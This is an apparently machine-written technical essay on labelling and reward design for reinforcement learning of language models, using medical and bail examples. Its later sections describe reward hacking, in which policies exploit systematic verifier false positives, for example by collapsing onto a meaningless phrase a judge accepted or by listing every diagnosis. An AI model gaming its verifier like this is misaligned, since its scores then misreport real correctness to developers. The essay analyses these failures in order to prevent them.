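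The alternative is to keep the spread of opinions, so that a three-to-two vote becomes a "soft label" of 0.6. Gitau favours this because borderline cases stay visibly borderline. Soft labels need more than two readers, since two can produce only 0, 0.5 or 1. A label of 0.6 means that 60% of the readers said pneumonia. It is easily mistaken for the patient's chance of having pneumonia, which could be much higher or lower. According to Elangovan and colleagues, soft labels still do not remove the ceiling, because a strong reader and a weak one remain hard to tell apart on disputed cases.

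Adjudication seems most worthwhile where a closer look could settle which label is right, and soft labels suit categories with unclear boundaries. Whichever method the developer chooses, it makes sense to store the individual votes, because they can't be recovered from the majority label.

### Outcomes that past decisions hide

Better readers and better voting don't help when a case has no outcome to record. This is the problem of selective labels, which the hiring manager had with rejected candidates. Researchers usually study it through bail, where the court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) points out that the cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, which makes it hard to tell whether an algorithm would do better than the judges.

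Training on the released defendants also changes what the model estimates. It estimates how likely a defendant is to fail to appear given that a judge already considered them safe to release, rather than how likely this is for defendants in general (De-Arteaga et al., 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*). Suppose judges release people with long criminal records only when a supportive family attends the hearing. The files don't mention families, so the model may learn that a long record doesn't raise the risk of failing to appear.

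A lot of information can be missing. If a court releases 80 of 100 defendants and 8 of them fail to appear, the number who would have failed to appear if everyone had been released is between 8 and 28. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem is also widespread outside criminal justice, especially where someone screens people in or out.

In medicine this is called verification bias, and it arises because doctors order the confirming test mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a radiologist flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Surgeons then biopsy all 170 flagged patients but only a tenth of the other 830, which turns up 2 of the 20 missed cancers. Among patients with a biopsy result, the radiologist appears to have caught 80 of 82 cancers, or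 98%, when the true figure is 80%. For healthy patients, the bias makes the radiologist look worse. The radiologist correctly cleared 90% of all healthy patients, but only 47% of those who had a biopsy (81 of 171).

### Remedies and what they assume

If the surgeons had chosen that tenth at random, we could correct the radiologist's detection rate simply by counting each of those patients ten times, which gives 20 missed cancers and brings the rate back to 80%. But surgeons choose patients for their own reasons, some of which are not recorded in the file.

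*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compared this kind of reweighting with four other methods on 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. Each method depends on an assumption that nobody can verify from the records.

| How to treat detained defendants | What this assumes |
|---|---|
| Record that they appeared in court | They would have come back on their own |
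| Record that they failed to appear | The judges were right to expect it |
| Leave them out | The released defendants are typical of everyone |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them | The file includes everything that influenced the judge, and every kind of defendant has some chance of release |
| Copy the outcomes of similar released defendants | People who look alike on file behave alike |

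The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice among three types of statistical model did. But on defendants whose outcomes were known, every combination of method and model scored about the same, between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Accuracy on these defendants was therefore almost no help in choosing a method, and the choice mattered most for defendants whose predictions nobody could check. Steging and Zbiegień suggest that the first two methods, though doubtful as predictions, could serve as lower and upper bounds.

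*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2021) fills in some of the gaps with the experts' own decisions. Where experts consistently agree about a type of case, their decision becomes the label. The method was tested in simulations where an outcome was recorded only if a person had decided to take up the case, as happens at child-abuse hotlines. Combining expert decisions with observed outcomes gave the best results except in the method's known failure mode. A bias that all the experts share is an obvious danger, since it also produces consistent decisions.

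Comparing judges who differ in leniency avoids some of these assumptions. Suppose cases reach judges more or less at random, and a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants while a lenient one releases 90 of 100. A developer can remove the 30 defendants the model rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90 and count how many of the remaining 60 failed to appear. Their outcomes are on file because the lenient judge released them all, and the count can be compared with that for the strict judge's 60. Kleinberg et al. and Lakkaraju et al. both used differences in leniency to compare algorithms with judges, according to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023). *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) corrected the algorithms themselves by using the near-random assignment of cases to New York judges, which made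 their predictions more accurate. The method requires the judges' caseloads to be alike, and it provides no outcomes for the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge detained.

An experiment can make the groups alike by design. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) develops a way to compare judges who see an algorithm's risk score with judges who don't. If cases are randomly assigned a score or no score, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would fail to appear if released. Suppose 6 in 100 people are released and fail to appear without the score, and 4 in 100 with it. Then, for every 100 cases, the judges with the score must have detained about two more people who would have failed to appear, although we can't identify which people they were. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on this approach, explains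 its main assumptions, which are that the outcome depends on the decision and not on how it was made, and that the decision in one person's case does not affect another person's outcome.

Such a trial compares ways of deciding but does not supply the missing labels. Getting them requires approving a small random sample of the people who would normally be refused. A lender might do this with small loans, but a court could hardly release a random sample of defendants it considers dangerous.

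If none of these assumptions is believable, a developer can still work with a range. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness to two groups of people. They can estimate the best available trade-offs exactly if, among people with the same recorded attributes, the outcome is unrelated to who was released. Without that assumption they get only bounds, but these are sometimes enough to improve an existing algorithm. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, if the data show that a yes-or-no algorithm is not among the best available, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

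## Turning the label into a reward

Suppose the hospital takes its label for the 74-year-old from the heart ultrasound report, which reads "heart failure with reduced ejection fraction". This means the heart pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. The policy writes sixteen answers. Some repeat the report's words, some use another name for the same disease, and some are wrong. The developer has to decide how far an answer may differ from the label and still earn credit.

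| The policy's answer | Right? | Exact match | Word overlap | Judge model with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure with reduced ejection fraction | Yes | 1 | 1 | Near 1 |
| Systolic heart failure | Yes, an older name for it | 0 | 0.29 | Near 1, if the judge knows the term |
| Heart failure with preserved ejection fraction | No | 0 | 0.71 | Near 0, if the judge notices the one word that differs |

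### Exact match and partial credit

Exact match is the strictest design:

r = 1 if y = y*, otherwise 0

Here y is the policy's answer and y* is the reference answer. This reward suits answers with only one short form, such as a number, a billing code, or yes or no. Developers usually add rules that treat trivial variants as equal, but no list of rules covers everything a physician might write for heart failure. *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that 60.3% of the reference answers in a collection of school mathematics questions were single numbers or expressions that a rule could check fairly easily, compared with 45.4% for college examinations in medicine, law, economics and other subjects.

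More training data doesn't make up for a rule that is too strict. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2026), the study's final version, reports that the trained model's accuracy fell from 26.2% to 16.9% when the number of college questions increased from 20,000 to 100,000 under a rule-based reward. The study did not isolate the cause, but the model may have been learning which wordings the rule accepts instead of which answers are right.

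Partial credit gives something for a near miss. A simple version counts words:

r = (words found in both answers) / (different words found in either)

"Heart failure with preserved ejection fraction" names the wrong condition but still gets a reward of 0.71, because it shares five of the seven different words that appear in the answer and the reference combined. In the earlier version of their study, Su and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics with this kind of word-overlap reward. The trained model scored 41.7%, compared with 43.4% before training and 57.2% when trained with all-or-nothing matching.

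Partial credit makes more sense for quantities, where a close answer is better than a distant one. If the model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital, the reward can be minus the size of the error. This trains the model to predict the median of the likely values, whereas penalizing the squared error trains it to predict the mean. Because a few patients stay for months, the mean can be days longer than the median.

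### Comparing an answer with a reference

A judge model, meaning a language model that scores another model's answers, can recognise "systolic heart failure" as correct. Su and colleagues show the judge the question, the reference answer and the last line of the policy's response, and instruct it to write 1 for a match or 0 for no match. The reward can be that digit, or it can be a "soft" score based on the judge's probabilities for the two digits:

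r = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1))

If the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to "1" and 0.2 to "0", the reward is 0.75.

To make a judge that needs less compute, Su and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model mark 160,000 answers, then trained a model a tenth of its size to reproduce the marks. They used the smaller model to train a policy on college exam questions with the multiple-choice options removed. Training with GRPO raised the policy's accuracy from 15.0% to 22.6% with a rule-based reward, 25.0% with the judge's yes-or-no verdicts, and 30.3% with its soft scores.

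Some of this gain may come from the test itself, because Su and colleagues used the same large model to train the judge and to mark the final test. They compared its marks with human marks on 500 answers and found strong agreement. But on outside benchmarks, a policy trained with soft scores beat one trained with the rule by only 1.0 percentage point in mathematics and 2.3 points in general subjects.

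The quality of the judge also matters. When Su and colleagues used a small judge without the special training, two reinforcement learning algorithms lowered the policy's accuracy, to 10.9% and 0.3%. They attributed this to the judge giving correct answers too low a probability. Accuracy did not fall when they used the same judge with a third algorithm, GRPO. It reached 27.1%, possibly because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

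This design suits free-form answers that a competent reader could mark using a reference answer. The references in these experiments were short, averaging about four words for the college questions and 30 to 50 for school mathematics, so the results provide little evidence about marking a ten-page legal opinion.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A developer can also do without a judge and measure how likely the policy was to give the reference answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. The policy writes out its reasoning, a program puts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go, and the policy computes the probability it would have given to those words:

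r = π(y* | x, z)

Here x is the question, z is the reasoning, and π is the policy's probability. The formula follows from exact match, which gives a reward of 1 only for y*, so the average reward for a piece of reasoning is the probability that the policy then writes y*. If that probability is 0.25, exact match gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree gives 0.25 every time. The average is the same, but VeriFree's training signal is less noisy.

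Zhou and colleagues trained models on about 61,000 questions from many fields. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from engineering to history, a model with 8 billion parameters improved from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when trained with a judge model. Its law score rose from 31.4% to 37.3% and its health score from 60.4% to 64.3%. The method rewards only one wording of each answer, so reasoning that leads towards "systolic heart failure" would earn little if the reference answer used another term for the same condition. Adding equivalent answers to a set of mathematics questions improved results slightly, but the problem could be larger in fields where wording varies more.

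Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. The probability of a longer answer is the product of many tokens' probabilities, so a single unlikely token can ruin it. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, take the average instead:

r = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

In an example from Yu and colleagues, a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first probability were 0.05, the product would be five times as large, but the average would rise only from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtract the average token probability that the policy gives the reference answer without any reasoning, so the reward is small when the answer is easy to guess.

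On four tests of general reasoning, this raised a small model's average score from 44.9 to 56.1, compared with 54.7 for a rule-based reward and 54.8 for a trained judge. When Yu and colleagues replaced the average with the probability of the whole answer, the score on one science test dropped from 55.4 to 33.5.

For references as long as a mathematical proof, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use the logarithm of the probability:

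r = log π(y* | x, z)

If the policy gives each of a proof's 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole proof has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, but its logarithm is a manageable −21. However, when logarithms are averaged, one hopeless attempt can outweigh several good ones. Suppose three attempts each give the reference a probability of 0.4 and a fourth gives it 0.0001. The average of the logarithms is −3.0, whereas the logarithm of the average is −1.2. Tang and colleagues' better-performing version, part of their JEPO method, averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

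On competition mathematics, JEPO did about as well on held-out questions as ordinary training with a checker. On proofs, the model trained with JEPO gave unseen reference proofs higher probabilities than one trained with supervised fine-tuning. This shows that the model's reasoning made known proofs more predictable, but not that the model could write a valid proof. The method is most attractive where experts have left many long worked answers and marking new ones is impractical.

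### Rewards for probabilities

The label for whether a patient returns to hospital within thirty days is yes or no, but the most useful answer is a probability. Suppose the true chance is 0.7. If a right-or-wrong reward counts any probability above 0.5 as "yes", all such answers get an average reward of 0.7, so the reward doesn't train the policy to answer 0.7 rather than 0.99.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, solves this problem. As a reward it is minus the squared error of the forecast, −(p − o)². If the true chance is q, the average reward is:

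−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p = q and positive everywhere else. The policy therefore gets the highest expected reward by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". The remaining loss, q(1 − q), comes from the randomness of the outcome, so no forecaster can avoid it.

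The logarithmic score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. It is also proper, since the slope of its average, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q. The table shows the average reward for several forecasts when the true chance q is 0.7.

| Stated probability | Right-or-wrong reward | Brier reward | Logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50, with a coin toss for ties | −0.25 | −0.69 |
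| 0.6 | 0.70 | −0.22 | −0.63 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | −0.30 | Minus infinity |

The two proper rules differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, the Brier rewards are almost the same, at −0.98 and −1.00, while the logarithmic rewards are −4.6 and −9.2. The logarithmic rule's sensitivity is useful for rare disasters, but it also lets a single confident miss outweigh many good forecasts. Developers can limit this effect by capping the penalty.

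The training algorithm can distort even a proper scoring rule. Suppose the policy gives two forecasts, 0.6 and 0.8, of the chance that each of ten patients will return, and seven do. For each patient who returns, the Brier rewards are −0.16 and −0.04, so the higher forecast scores 0.06 above the group's mean. For each patient who doesn't, the rewards are −0.36 and −0.64, so the higher forecast scores 0.14 below the mean. Over the ten patients these differences cancel exactly (7 × 0.06 = 3 × 0.14), as they should when the true rate is halfway between the forecasts. But GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which turns every difference into +1 or −1. The higher forecast's total is then 7 − 3 = 4, and training pushes the policy towards overconfidence. The simplest remedy is to leave out the division.

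### Adding confidence to correctness

A physician reading a model's diagnosis would like to know both the disease and how far to trust the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for both with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The policy gives an answer and a confidence p, and earns:

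R = c − (p − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This looks easy to exploit, because a policy could avoid the penalty entirely by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. To see why that doesn't pay, take an answer that is right with probability a. The best confidence to state is a, for the reason given above, and the unavoidable Brier loss is then a(1 − a). The average reward is:

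a − a(1 − a) = a²

An answer that is right 80% of the time earns 0.64, one that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36, and the absurd answer earns 0. Since a² rises with a, the policy maximizes its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right, so accuracy and calibration do not conflict.

The proof depends on the correctness term. With the Brier term alone, the 80% answer would earn −0.16 and the absurd answer would still earn 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a policy this way, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect. The logarithmic score has a similar weakness even with the correctness term, because any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right earns less than the absurd one. In a small guessing game that Damani and colleagues designed to be very uncertain, the policy trained with the logarithmic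 score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while the policy trained with the Brier score guessed correctly 34.4% of the time.

The main experiment used 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. Calibration error was the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

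| Training of a 7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training on correctness made the model's confidence less reliable on new kinds of question, while RLCR made it more reliable with almost no loss of accuracy. RLCR's error of 0.21 is still large, because it means that stated confidence missed actual accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. The benefit also varied by model. For the newer Qwen3-8B, the error on familiar kinds of question was still 0.23 with RLCR, compared with 0.36 with correctness training. A hospital would therefore need to check the model's confidence on its own patients.

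### Rewards for abstaining

Sometimes the best answer is "I don't know". Under a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess never costs anything, so the policy learns to guess. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering earns a − λ(1 − a) on average, which is better than 0 when:

a > λ / (1 + λ)

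| Penalty λ for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

The paper suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A developer can also choose the threshold τ first and set the rewards from it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a reward of 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds τ. With a threshold of 85%, a right answer gets 0.15 and a wrong one gets −0.85.

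Designers can easily set a threshold without meaning to. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the common scheme of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer fixes the threshold at 50%, however serious a mistake would be. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), which includes medical examination questions, keeps +1 and −1 but makes the abstention reward adjustable. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 50% to 75%.

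These thresholds would maximise reward for a policy that accurately estimated its chance of being correct, but trained models often behave differently. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews research in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the instructed threshold was only 10%. In another study, the model's decisions hardly changed with the threshold, even though researchers stated it in the prompt during reinforcement learning.

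The policy can also learn to abstain every time. If it is right 20% of the time and the penalty is 1, it loses 0.6 on average whenever it answers, so abstaining scores higher. Once all sixteen of its responses are "I don't know", every reward is 0, and GRPO, which compares rewards within the group, has no reward gradient. The policy then gets no further practice at a question it might have learned to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and notes that several teams have run into it, including one that called it an "abstention trap".

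Training for stated confidence, as in RLCR, avoids that trap and lets the threshold be chosen after training. The choice depends on how bad a wrong diagnosis is compared with no diagnosis. That is a value judgement, and a screening clinic and an emergency department may reasonably choose different thresholds for the same model. A model trained to abstain learns mainly whether its chance of being right is above or below one threshold. When Damani and colleagues trained one with a threshold of 50%, its calibration error was 0.31, against 0.03 for RLCR. However, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that models trained separately for each penalty did better at high penalties than a model with a threshold applied afterwards. If mistakes are very harmful and the harm is unlikely to change, an abstention reward may be worth the trouble.

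### Combining several terms

Developers often want several things at once, such as a right answer, an honest confidence, a readable layout and a reasonable length. The usual method is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

In the judge-based training that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison, a right answer scored 1. The reward function subtracted 0.5 for a faulty layout and 0.05 for each unit of difference from the reference answer's length, up to ten units. With a correct layout, a right answer of a very different length still scored 0.5, while a wrong answer scored at most 0. If the length penalty had been 0.15 per unit, that right answer would have scored −0.5, less than a wrong answer with a correct layout and the expected length.

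Badly chosen weights in RLCR can cause the same problem. If correctness counts for only half as much as the Brier term, the best average reward becomes a² − 0.5a, which is negative whenever a is below 0.5. The policy then earns more by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence than by making an honest attempt with a 40% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that correctness must have at least as much weight as the Brier term to rule this out.

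A weight that works well for one task may not suit another. Tang and colleagues combined their reward with direct training on the reference answer, and found that the direct training worked best with a weight of 0.01 or less for short answers but about 1 for long ones. Adding a second measure of correctness doesn't always help. When Yu and colleagues combined their probability reward with a rule-based check on mathematics questions, one test score rose from 44.8 to 48.8 and another fell from 50.0 to 49.0.

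Even sensible weights can fail on hard questions, because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If all sixteen answers are wrong, correctness cancels out and the minor terms alone determine the advantages. Suppose fifteen of the wrong answers lose 0.10 for length and one loses 0.05. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that one answer has an advantage of +3.87, the same as if it were the only right answer among sixteen. Making the length penalty ten times smaller doesn't help, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. The policy would therefore learn about length from the questions it answers worst. Developers can prevent this by discarding groups without a right answer, or by applying the minor terms only to right answers.

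## Measuring the verifier's errors before and during training

Suppose the correct diagnosis is heart failure with reduced ejection fraction. A judge model produces a false negative if it rejects "systolic heart failure" because it doesn't recognise the synonym, and a false positive if it overlooks the word "preserved" and accepts heart failure with preserved ejection fraction. Training can repeat such mistakes thousands of times, so a developer needs to know how common they are and whether the policy can learn to cause them.

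### Error rates and J

Youden's J combines the two error rates in one number:

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so J is 0.7, and the policy is right only 10% of the time. Out of 100 answers, we would expect:

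| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 72 | 90 |

The update still favours right answers, even though two-thirds of the rewarded answers (18 of 27) are wrong. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's mean, which is 0.27 here. A right answer receives 0.9 on average, 0.63 above the mean, and a wrong one receives 0.2, or 0.07 below it. With a perfect verifier the mean would be 0.1, so a right answer would be 0.9 above it and a wrong one 0.1 below. The verifier's errors multiply both differences by J, which is 0.7.

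GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is J/σ. This gap is 1/0.30 = 3.33 with the perfect verifier and 0.7/0.444 = 1.58 with the faulty one. The faulty verifier's signal is therefore a little less than half as strong, although J is only 30% lower.

Measured error rates vary widely. Gupta and Joshi report that on one mathematics test a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A judge model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. Rule-based checkers do worse outside mathematics, and on general science questions they accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers.

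### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a whole training run. If p is the policy's chance of giving a wrong answer to a question and η is the size of the training steps, then in the simplest case p changes at the rate:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

Everything on the right side of the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out; if it is zero, the policy drifts; and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. The paper's title refers to the claim that, as long as J is positive, verifier errors change how fast the policy learns but not the final result.

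They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 programming problems and randomly flipping the software tests' verdicts. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
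| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The verifier in the second row has the same error rates as the one in the worked example, and it produced almost three-quarters of the gain that a perfect verifier did.

In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives, and J/σ may explain why. If the policy is right 10% of the time, a verifier that makes only false negatives accepts 3% of answers, so σ is 0.17 and J/σ is 1.76. A verifier that makes only false positives accepts 73%, and J/σ is 0.68. With groups of eight answers, which Rad and colleagues used, the difference is smaller but in the same direction. By the same formula, false negatives would do more harm once the policy was right 90% of the time.

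These results support the claim about the direction of learning better than the claim about its final result. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. The experiments also left out the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, training with that penalty settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that point depends on J. Verifier errors would then also lower the final accuracy, however long training lasted.

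### Errors a policy can learn to use

In those experiments the same wrong program could pass once and fail the next time, whereas real verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error systematic if it depends on some feature of the question or the answer. A policy can learn to produce or avoid such a feature, but it can't control random errors. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy produces the feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

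A high J before training doesn't rule out collapse. Suppose a verifier accepts any diagnosis that mentions the disease in the reference. Of 100 answers, 20 name the right disease, 75 name a wrong one, and 5 list every common cause of breathlessness, which the developer counts as wrong. The verifier accepts all 20 right answers and only 5 of the 80 wrong ones, so J is 0.94. But it rewards every list and only 21% of the answers that name one disease (20 of 95), so training will favour lists. As lists replace other answers, J falls towards zero, though it never becomes negative because the verifier never rejects a right answer.

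Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of verifier errors on sums of decimal numbers, where they could always compute the true answer. With a perfect verifier, their two main models improved from about 20% to 90% correct. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, even when the verifier at first rejected nearly every right answer because of the language it was written in. The models found ways around the language rule and then improved.

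Systematic false positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were only close to correct, nearly every answer was earning a reward by about step 50, so there was nothing left to learn from and accuracy stopped rising. Other verifiers accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Accuracy plateaued with one such word and fell almost to zero with another.

The difference came from the kind of answer each word appeared in. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the "conditional advantage", the average advantage, under the true reward, of answers that have a given feature. In the diagnosis example, the true reward has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so a list, whose true reward is 0, has an advantage of (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. Common features with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, while common features with a positive one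 tended to cause a plateau. Rare features with a negative conditional advantage usually faded. A developer can calculate the conditional advantage before training, but only for features that someone has thought to look for.

The verifier's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained models did. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the verifier accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the true value. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because the reward pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

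They had planted these errors, but policies also find errors that occur naturally. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the same meaningless phrase because the judge model accepted it. Scoring against rubrics has similar problems.

Not every repeated error is exploitable. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small programming models on 250 tasks, using either a reward based on the roughly three tests that came with each task or one based on about a hundred extra tests. The weaker tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the main model's scores under the two rewards differed by only 0.20 points, and the share of wrong programs earning rewards did not grow. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and their mistakes differed from task to task, so the models may have had no general trick to learn.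 These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and stronger ones may find exploits that they could not.

### Labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

A verifier can compare answers perfectly and still give wrong rewards if the label is wrong. Suppose the hospital's record lists pneumonia for a patient with heart failure, and the policy also tends to answer "pneumonia". For this patient, every correct answer gets a reward of 0 and "pneumonia" gets 1, so J is negative, even if it is high on average over all patients. If the record listed a disease that the policy never gives as an answer, all sixteen rewards would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the case. Plausible label errors are therefore more harmful, and they may be common where a model learned from the same sort of notes that supply the labels.

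Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on 12,769 mathematics problems, using a model's own wrong answers as the labels. The trained model scored 8 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct labels. But its average reward during training was 149% higher, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the run was going unusually well. When allowed several tries at each problem, the trained model also solved fewer problems than it had before training.

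Earlier work had found much less harm from wrong labels. Zhu and Kang examined one of the data sets behind that conclusion and found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong labels were right, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form of the answer.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a large loss. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% without flips. Zhu and Kang's model lost a little over 3 points on the same test with half its labels wrong. Tolerance of wrong rewards also depends on the model, since another model in the first study collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped.

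Zhu and Kang's last experiment is the closest to professional work. It used a public set of questions that a model must turn into database queries, with reference queries written by people. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of the reference queries by hand and had to correct 372. Training on the corrected set instead of the original raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models, all much larger than those in the other experiments here.

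### Gains from random rewards

If J is zero, a policy should on average learn nothing. But in a study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family with random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Models from two other families improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the reason.

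Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, which limits how far one update can change a probability, because it might favour habits the model already has. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that this effect was at most about a seventeenth of the size of the ordinary training signal. Their model often improved even with clipping switched off.

Others think the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that they were in Qwen's original training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that training with spurious rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

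Chen and colleagues prefer to explain the gains by the model's strength, because a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. They cite a strong Llama-family model that improved and a weaker Qwen model that did not. However, they say the Llama model's predecessors had also seen the test, so the comparison shows that contamination is not sufficient for a gain but does not show whether it is necessary.

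The newest evidence makes it less likely that contamination alone explains the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved versions of one model from different stages of its original training. Random rewards raised one version's accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, but four of its eight runs produced most of that gain. Across twelve versions from the later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. In another test, two versions trained on the same answers and random rewards, and the later version gained more. Mao and colleagues conclude that training can bring out abilities a model already has, even when the rewards don't depend on which answers are right.

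A rising test score doesn't prove that a verifier works. To check, a developer can train a second copy of the model with random rewards and compare the two copies' scores, preferably over several runs of each and on test cases newer than the model.

### Auditing the verifier

In an audit, people first mark a sample of answers without seeing the verifier's verdicts. Zhu and Kang did this for a judge model they used to clean their data. Whenever they found a mistake, they revised the judge's instructions and drew a new sample, because the old one could no longer give a fair estimate. The final sample of 100 contained no errors. If the judge's true error rate were 3%, that would happen only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the rate is probably below 3%.

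The sample should come from the policy's own answers, and the developer should calculate the two error rates separately. The rarer kind of answer limits the precision. In the earlier example, a sample of 200 would contain about 20 right answers and 180 wrong ones, and the standard error of J would be:

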